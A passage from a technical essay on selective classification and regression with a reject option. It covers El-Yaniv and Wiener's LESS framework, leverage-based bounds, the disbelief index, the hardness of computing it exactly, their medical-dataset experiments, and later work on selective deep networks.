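is in F by convexity and predicts exactly f̂(x) + ε. Because squared loss is convex, the training error of f′ is at most the same weighted average of the errors of f̂ and f, so it too is within the limit. The constrained fit does at least as well as f′. A regressor that disagrees by more than ε therefore cannot escape the test, and the same argument works below f̂(x).

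The learner can also compute, without fixing ε, how far the prediction at x can move from f̂(x) before the training error exceeds the limit. This distance bounds |f*(x) − f̂(x)|. The extra training error grows at least in proportion to the distance moved, so a simple search can find the bound for any convex class with a solver for constrained fits.

Linear regression needs no search. Let X now be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, y the column of labels, β̂ the least-squares coefficients and x0 a new input written as a row. Forcing the prediction at x0 up by c changes the coefficients by cK, where

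K = (XᵀX)⁺x0ᵀ(x0(XᵀX)⁺x0ᵀ)⁺

and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when that exists. The residuals of a least-squares fit are orthogonal to every column of X, so the total squared error rises by exactly c²‖XK‖². Setting the new total equal to σ²‖Xβ̂ − y‖² and solving for c gives Theorem 5.3 of the 2012 paper. With probability at least 1 − δ, for any x0,

|f*(x0) − f̂(x0)| ≤ (‖Xβ̂ − y‖ / ‖XK‖) · √(σ² − 1)

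The learner inverts one k-by-k matrix for the whole data set, and each new input then costs about k² multiplications.

### The order of rejection depends only on the inputs

The theorem has a consequence that El-Yaniv and Wiener did not draw. Suppose XᵀX is invertible and x0 is not zero, and let h(x0) = x0(XᵀX)⁻¹x0ᵀ. This number is the leverage of x0, a standard measure of how far an input lies from the training inputs relative to their spread. Then K = (XᵀX)⁻¹x0ᵀ/h(x0), and

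‖XK‖² = KᵀXᵀXK = x0(XᵀX)⁻¹x0ᵀ / h(x0)² = 1/h(x0)

So 1/‖XK‖ = √h(x0), and the bound becomes

|f*(x0) − f̂(x0)| ≤ ‖Xβ̂ − y‖ · √(σ² − 1) · √h(x0)

Only the last factor varies between new inputs, and it contains no labels. The labels therefore affect how many inputs the learner rejects at a given ε, but not the order in which it rejects them.

Take an intercept and one feature, with training inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. For this case Penn State's course notes on regression give the leverage as 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², which here is 0.2 + x²/10. Let the labels be −1, −2, 0, 0 and 3. The least-squares line is y = x, with a total squared error of 4. If σ² were 1.25 (far too optimistic for five examples, but convenient), the limit would be 5. With ε = 1:

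| New input | Leverage | Total squared error after a push of 1 | Bound on distance from f* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 9.00 | 0.45 | answer |
| 2 | 0.6 | 5.67 | 0.77 | answer |
| 4 | 1.8 | 4.56 | 1.34 | abstain |

At input 4, the line can tilt enough to change the prediction while hardly moving near the data, so the bound there is three times the bound at 0. The learner answers for inputs between about −2.8 and 2.8. Doubling the residuals would double every bound and shrink that range to between about −0.7 and 0.7, but it would not change how the inputs rank by their bounds.

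The classical standard error of a fitted value gives the same order. Penn State's *Confidence Interval for the Mean Response* writes it as √(MSE · h(x0)), where MSE is the total squared error divided by m − k. The classical confidence band for a whole regression line has a half-width of √(k · F) standard errors, where F is a percentile of the F-distribution. In Theorem 5.3, the multiplier is √((m − k)(σ² − 1)) instead. With 30 examples and two coefficients, the 95% band corresponds to σ² ≈ 1.24. As m grows, the band narrows like 1/√m, whereas the theorem's bound narrows only like m^(−1/4) if σ² − 1 shrinks like 1/√m. But the theorem does not require the true relationship to be linear or the errors to be normal with equal variance. It still requires a valid σ and examples drawn independently from one distribution.

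If the noise variance differs between labels, though, leverage may rank inputs badly even where the bound is valid. In the example, suppose the true function is linear and only the label at 2 is noisy. An error of 1 in that label moves the fitted line by 0.2 + 0.2x, which is 0.2 at 0 and 0 at −1. Leverage still ranks −1 as riskier than 0.

### Later regression with abstention

El-Yaniv and Wiener found only scattered uses of rejection in regression before 2012. Much of the later work is closer to Chow's rule and abstains where the labels are noisy. *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (2020) uses the conditional variance (the spread of labels at a given input) and fixes the share of inputs to reject. In *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023), each rejection counts as a loss of c, and the optimal rule predicts the mean label and abstains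 where the conditional variance exceeds c. Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, predict a full distribution of labels and reject a fixed share of inputs where that distribution is most uncertain. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) states the usual goal of such methods as low average loss on the accepted inputs at sufficient coverage.

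If the noise in the five-point example is equal everywhere, a rule based on conditional variance gives no basis for treating 4 differently from 0.

In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) proposed a predictor that abstains when its expected regret, the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true distribution, exceeds a set threshold. For Bayesian linear regression with constant noise and a flat prior, the expected regret at x is the noise variance times the leverage, so the predictor rejects inputs in the order implied by Theorem 5.3. They described their framework as, to their knowledge, the first principled one for finding inputs on which the training data are insufficient, and did not cite the 2012 paper. Their method adds a correction for noise that varies in a known way. It gives noisy training points less weight, which repairs the ranking at −1.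 In simulations with cubic curves and uneven noise, rejecting by expected regret gave the lowest regret at every sample size. Rejecting by total uncertainty did nearly as well on small samples but worse on larger ones, where noise made up most of the total.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, joined the two aims. Let A(x) be the loss at x that even the ideal predictor suffers and E(x) the regret. To maximize coverage under limits on both average loss and average regret, a selector should accept x when

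(1 − λ) · A(x) + λ · E(x) ≤ t

for some threshold t and some λ between ½ and 1. At λ = ½ this is rejection by total expected loss, and at λ = 1 by regret alone. A learner has to estimate both quantities, and leverage tracks E(x) only if the class contains the true mean. If the mean label is x² and the inputs are equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, the best line is flat at 2. At 0, where leverage is lowest, that line is off by 2.

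## What the experiments tested and found

To decide whether to answer an input, the regression strategy needs two constrained fits. In classification one is enough, because there is only one other label to try. El-Yaniv and Wiener let f̃x be the rule with the lowest training error among those that give x the opposite label to f̂(x). They called the resulting rise in training error the disbelief index:

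D(x) = R̂(f̃x) − R̂(f̂)

In the six-point threshold sample with one wrong label, 0.12 and 0.44 are negative and 0.31, 0.52, 0.70 and 0.93 are positive. A cut-off between 0.44 and 0.52 makes one mistake, at 0.31, and no cut-off makes fewer. This rule labels 0.8 positive. To label 0.8 negative, the cut-off must move above it, which adds mistakes at 0.52 and 0.70, so D(0.8) = 2/6. The same rule labels 0.2 negative. Moving the cut-off down to 0.2 corrects the mistake at 0.31 but creates one at 0.44, so D(0.2) = 0 and both labels fit the sample equally well.

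Thresholding the index reproduces LESS exactly. Write r for the radius of the low-error set. LESS abstains on x if and only if D(x) ≤ r:

- If D(x) ≤ r, then f̃x belongs to the low-error set. So does f̂, and the two disagree at x, so LESS abstains.
- If D(x) > r, suppose some rule f′ in the set gave x the opposite label to f̂. No such rule has a lower training error than f̃x, so R̂(f′) ≥ R̂(f̃x) > R̂(f̂) + r. This puts f′ outside the set, a contradiction. All members therefore agree with f̂, and LESS answers.

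The 2011 proof gives only the first direction, and Wiener and El-Yaniv added the second in 2015. The argument does not require a convex class, unlike its counterpart in regression. The index also ranks inputs without requiring a choice of radius, so a user can reject those with the lowest index first and trace how the error falls as coverage shrinks.

### Why the exact index is hard to compute

With clean labels, standard methods can quickly find a linear classifier that fits the sample by solving a system of linear inequalities, one per example. With noisy labels, no classifier satisfies every inequality, so the learner must find one that satisfies as many as possible. Wiener and El-Yaniv pointed out that efficient algorithms can get within a factor of two of the best count, but not arbitrarily close. A factor of two is useless here, because if the best rule labels 90 of 100 examples correctly,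 a rule that gets 45 right would qualify. Forcing the label of x adds an inequality that must hold, and the general problem with mandatory inequalities has no efficient approximation at all.

They left open whether the difficulty persists when the inputs follow a convenient distribution such as a Gaussian. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, showed that it does, assuming that learning with errors, a standard cryptographic problem, is hard. In their construction, the labels alternate in thin parallel stripes across a secret direction, so the best linear classifier does only slightly better than guessing. A learner that came close to that classifier's error would reveal that the labels are not random, which would solve the cryptographic problem. Under this assumption, no algorithm with running time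 polynomial in the number of features k can get within 1/(log k)^c of the lowest error, for any c above ½. Exactly minimizing training error on a large enough sample would get that close, so it is hard too.

Wiener and El-Yaniv noted that inputs spread evenly over a sphere are among the worst for pointwise-competitive learning, unless the class contains only linear classifiers through the origin. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extended the hardness result to that class for Gaussian inputs. These classifiers use only an input's direction, which is uniform on the sphere when inputs are Gaussian, so the result also covers the favourable case. But in all these constructions f* is barely better than a coin flip, so efficient algorithms may still exist for milder noise.

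Exact computation has become practical for small problems. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied how often nearly equally accurate classifiers contradict each other. For each person in a dataset, they computed the most accurate linear classifier that reverses that person's prediction, which is the same as f̃x. They used integer programming, a search that returns upper and lower bounds on the lowest possible error and stops when the two meet. On data about 5,380 criminal defendants, classifiers within one percentage point of the lowest training error gave conflicting predictions for 44% of the defendants. A pool of 1,100 logistic regression models, which is easier to compute than the full set, revealed conflicts for only 10%.

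Marx and colleagues allowed six hours per dataset for these fits. LESS's guarantee can still hold when a search runs out of time. If the search's lower bound on the error of f̃x exceeds the error of the best rule found by more than r, no rule in the low-error set reverses that rule's label at x, so the learner can safely answer. Otherwise the learner abstains, perhaps unnecessarily. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) criticizes the integer programs as slow and limited to linear classifiers.

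In *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, He and Little (2023) proved that, for points in general position, an optimal classifier can be found by checking only the planes that pass through as many data points as there are features. With N points and D features this takes time of order N^(D+1), which grows exponentially with the number of features. With 150 points and three features, their algorithm takes at most 1.2 seconds, while they estimated that an earlier exact method would take 317 years.

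### The approximation and the medical tests

El-Yaniv and Wiener approximated the index with support vector machines (SVMs) instead of computing it exactly. An SVM fits a boundary with a wide margin, and a constant C sets the penalty for training points on the wrong side. El-Yaniv and Wiener set C to 10^5 so that training errors would count far more than margin width. To force the label of x, they added x to the training set with the opposite label and a weight ten times that of all the other points combined. The index varied greatly from sample to sample, so they computed it on 11 bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the training set, and took the median.

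Even with a very large C, an SVM minimizes the total size of its errors rather than their number, so a single point far on the wrong side can shift the boundary. On a dataset of 283 records and three features, apparently the Haberman breast cancer data that El-Yaniv and Wiener also used, He and Little found that the best linear classifier labels 77.0% of the training records correctly. A tuned SVM labeled 72.1% correctly, which is 14 fewer records. The approximate index is the difference between two such imperfect fits, so it can be too high or too low. It can even be negative, although the true index never is.

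The experiments compared the disbelief index with the usual method for SVMs, which rejects the inputs closest to the decision boundary. That method gives high confidence to inputs far from the boundary even if no training data lie nearby. The disbelief index is high where training points are dense, because reversing a label there means mislabelling many neighbours. Wiener and El-Yaniv illustrated the difference with the boundary y = sin x and labels that were wrong 5% of the time. With 50 training points and a polynomial kernel of degree 5, the index followed the curve much more closely than distance did. The two methods had similar error at high coverage, but the index had lower error below 60% coverage.

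The main tests used six medical datasets from the public UCI repository: Hypo, Pima, Hepatitis, Haberman, BUPA and Breast. The results are averages over 500 repetitions, each with 100 training points and 200 test points drawn at random (29 test points for Hepatitis, which is small). With linear classifiers, the index gave lower error than distance on five datasets and tied on Hepatitis. In 2015 Wiener and El-Yaniv added tests with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which lets the boundary bend around individual points, and the index gave lower error on all six datasets.

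The most striking result was on Pima, a diabetes dataset. Rejecting inputs by distance never brought the error below 8%, however many were rejected, whereas rejecting them by the index brought it steadily down to zero. On Haberman, the index gave a lower error at coverages below 80% than distance gave at any coverage.

Some of this advantage may come from parts of the procedure other than the index. The 11 bootstrap samples smooth the ranking, and El-Yaniv and Wiener did not report a version of the distance method with the same smoothing. With 100 training points the index moves in steps of 0.01, so many test points tie. They broke ties by distance from the boundary, so the winning method partly combined the index with distance. The error bars also understate the uncertainty. Haberman has only 306 records, so each repetition reshuffled nearly the same 300 patients, and the spread across repetitions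 does not show how the result would vary with new patients.

Both papers acknowledge that the procedure is also slow. Ranking 200 test points takes about 2,200 SVM fits, compared with one for the distance method. Wiener and El-Yaniv suggested speeding it up by computing the accept-or-reject decision on a large unlabelled sample and training a second classifier to predict it. Exact fits may now be practical for the smallest of these problems. At He and Little's speed, and with a small change to enforce the label of x, the 1.1 million fits behind the linear Haberman result would take about three days. For Pima, which has eight features, a single exact fit by the same method would take days.

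### The regression tests

Linear regression needs no approximation, because the constrained fits have a closed form. El-Yaniv and Wiener ran their method on ten of the 14 regression datasets in the LIBSVM collection, leaving out two with fewer than 200 records and two with more than 150,000 features. They showed results for five (bodyfat, cadata, cpusmall, housing and space) and did not explain the choice. In each of 200 trials, they fitted a regressor to 30 examples and ranked 200 test points by the bound in Theorem 5.3. The comparison method ranked them by distance to the nearest training point.

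Unlike the classification tests, these tests measured closeness to f* directly. El-Yaniv and Wiener used a regressor fitted to the whole dataset as a stand-in for f*, which is reasonable because the two would be identical if the dataset were the entire population. On all five datasets, the predictions selected using the bound were closer to the stand-in's than those selected using nearest-neighbour distance. The bound also gave lower test error on four datasets, with no significant difference on the fifth.

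The method benefits from the small training samples. The housing data have 13 features, so the regressor estimates at least 13 coefficients from 30 examples and may be far from f* on many inputs. Abstaining on those inputs then removes a large part of the error. With thousands of examples, most of the remaining error would come from noise and the limits of linear regression, and the bound carries little information about either.

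### The guarantee was never in force

All these experiments test how well the index or the bound ranks inputs. They do not test the guarantee of agreement with f*, because it depends on the threshold, which El-Yaniv and Wiener did not use. In a footnote to the regression tests, they explained that they needed the theorem only for ranking, so any constant above 1 could replace σ².

In the classification tests, the threshold would have rejected every input. With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the radius of the low-error set is about 1.7 even for a class of VC dimension 1, and about 3.6 for linear classifiers with eight features, as on Pima. Training error is a fraction of the sample, so it cannot rise by more than 1, and every input falls below the threshold.

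A radius just below 1 would not be enough either. A linear classifier can label every input negative, and its training error is then the share of positive training labels. The index of a positive prediction, which is the extra training error from reversing it, is therefore at most that share minus R̂(f̂). The same holds for negative predictions with the share of negative labels. If the classes are balanced and f̂ mislabels 20% of the sample, no index exceeds 0.3. With eight features, the radius falls below 0.3 only at about 33,000 examples, and LESS abstains on every input until then. The whole Pima dataset, by comparison, has 768 records.

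The same gap appears on a larger scale in the defendant data. Marx and colleagues recommended choosing the error margin so that the set of near-best classifiers probably contains the one with the lowest true error, which is the principle behind LESS. They reported results for a margin of one percentage point, but LESS's radius for their training set of about 4,300 people and 18 features is 1.01, or 101 percentage points.

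### Very expressive classes

Wiener and El-Yaniv claimed protection from overfitting for every class, however expressive, but for some classes LESS provides it only by rejecting every new input. Suppose the class can fit any labels on the training sample together with any one new input x. Then neither f̂ nor f̃x makes any training mistakes, so the disbelief index D(x) is 0 and LESS rejects x.

A linear selective classifier must decline to classify every new example when there are at least as many features as training examples, if the points are in general position. For example, a classifier trained on 5,000 genes from 100 patients would have to reject every new patient.

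An SVM with an RBF kernel can also fit any labels on distinct points if C is large enough. The exact index for that class is zero at every new input, so the six wins in the RBF tests must come from the approximation, not from LESS. A finite C presumably keeps the boundary fairly smooth, so that forcing the label of x also reverses the labels of some neighbours. The size of this effect ranked inputs well, though the theory behind LESS does not explain why.

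### From agreement with f* to a limit on error

Large neural networks can fit arbitrary labels too, so El-Yaniv's later work on them pursued a different guarantee. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a trained network, a confidence score and a target for the selective risk. Their algorithm searches for a cut-off on the score and uses labelled examples to bound the error rate above it. If the network makes no mistakes on 1,000 accepted examples, for instance, its true error rate on accepted inputs is very unlikely to exceed 0.7%, because with a higher rate it would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of making none. The bound holds for a network of any size, provided that these examples were not used to train it. On ImageNet, a large image collection, the method guaranteed with probability 99.9% that the correct label was among the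 network's top five guesses for 98% of accepted images, at a coverage of almost 60%. Unlike pointwise competitiveness, this guarantee concerns the true labels, but it applies only to the average over accepted inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, then built the reject option into the network and judged it by its trade-off between risk and coverage.

That trade-off is still the usual measure. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a classifier's accuracy falls below that of their ideal ordering at each coverage c. Once c exceeds the classifier's overall accuracy a, the ideal ordering has an accuracy of a/c. A classifier that is right on 74% of inputs could reach 92.5% accuracy at 80% coverage, so if it reaches only 85%, its gap is 7.5 percentage points. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) uses the same measure. A classifier can score well on these measures while disagreeing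 with f* on many inputs, as long as its answers are right.
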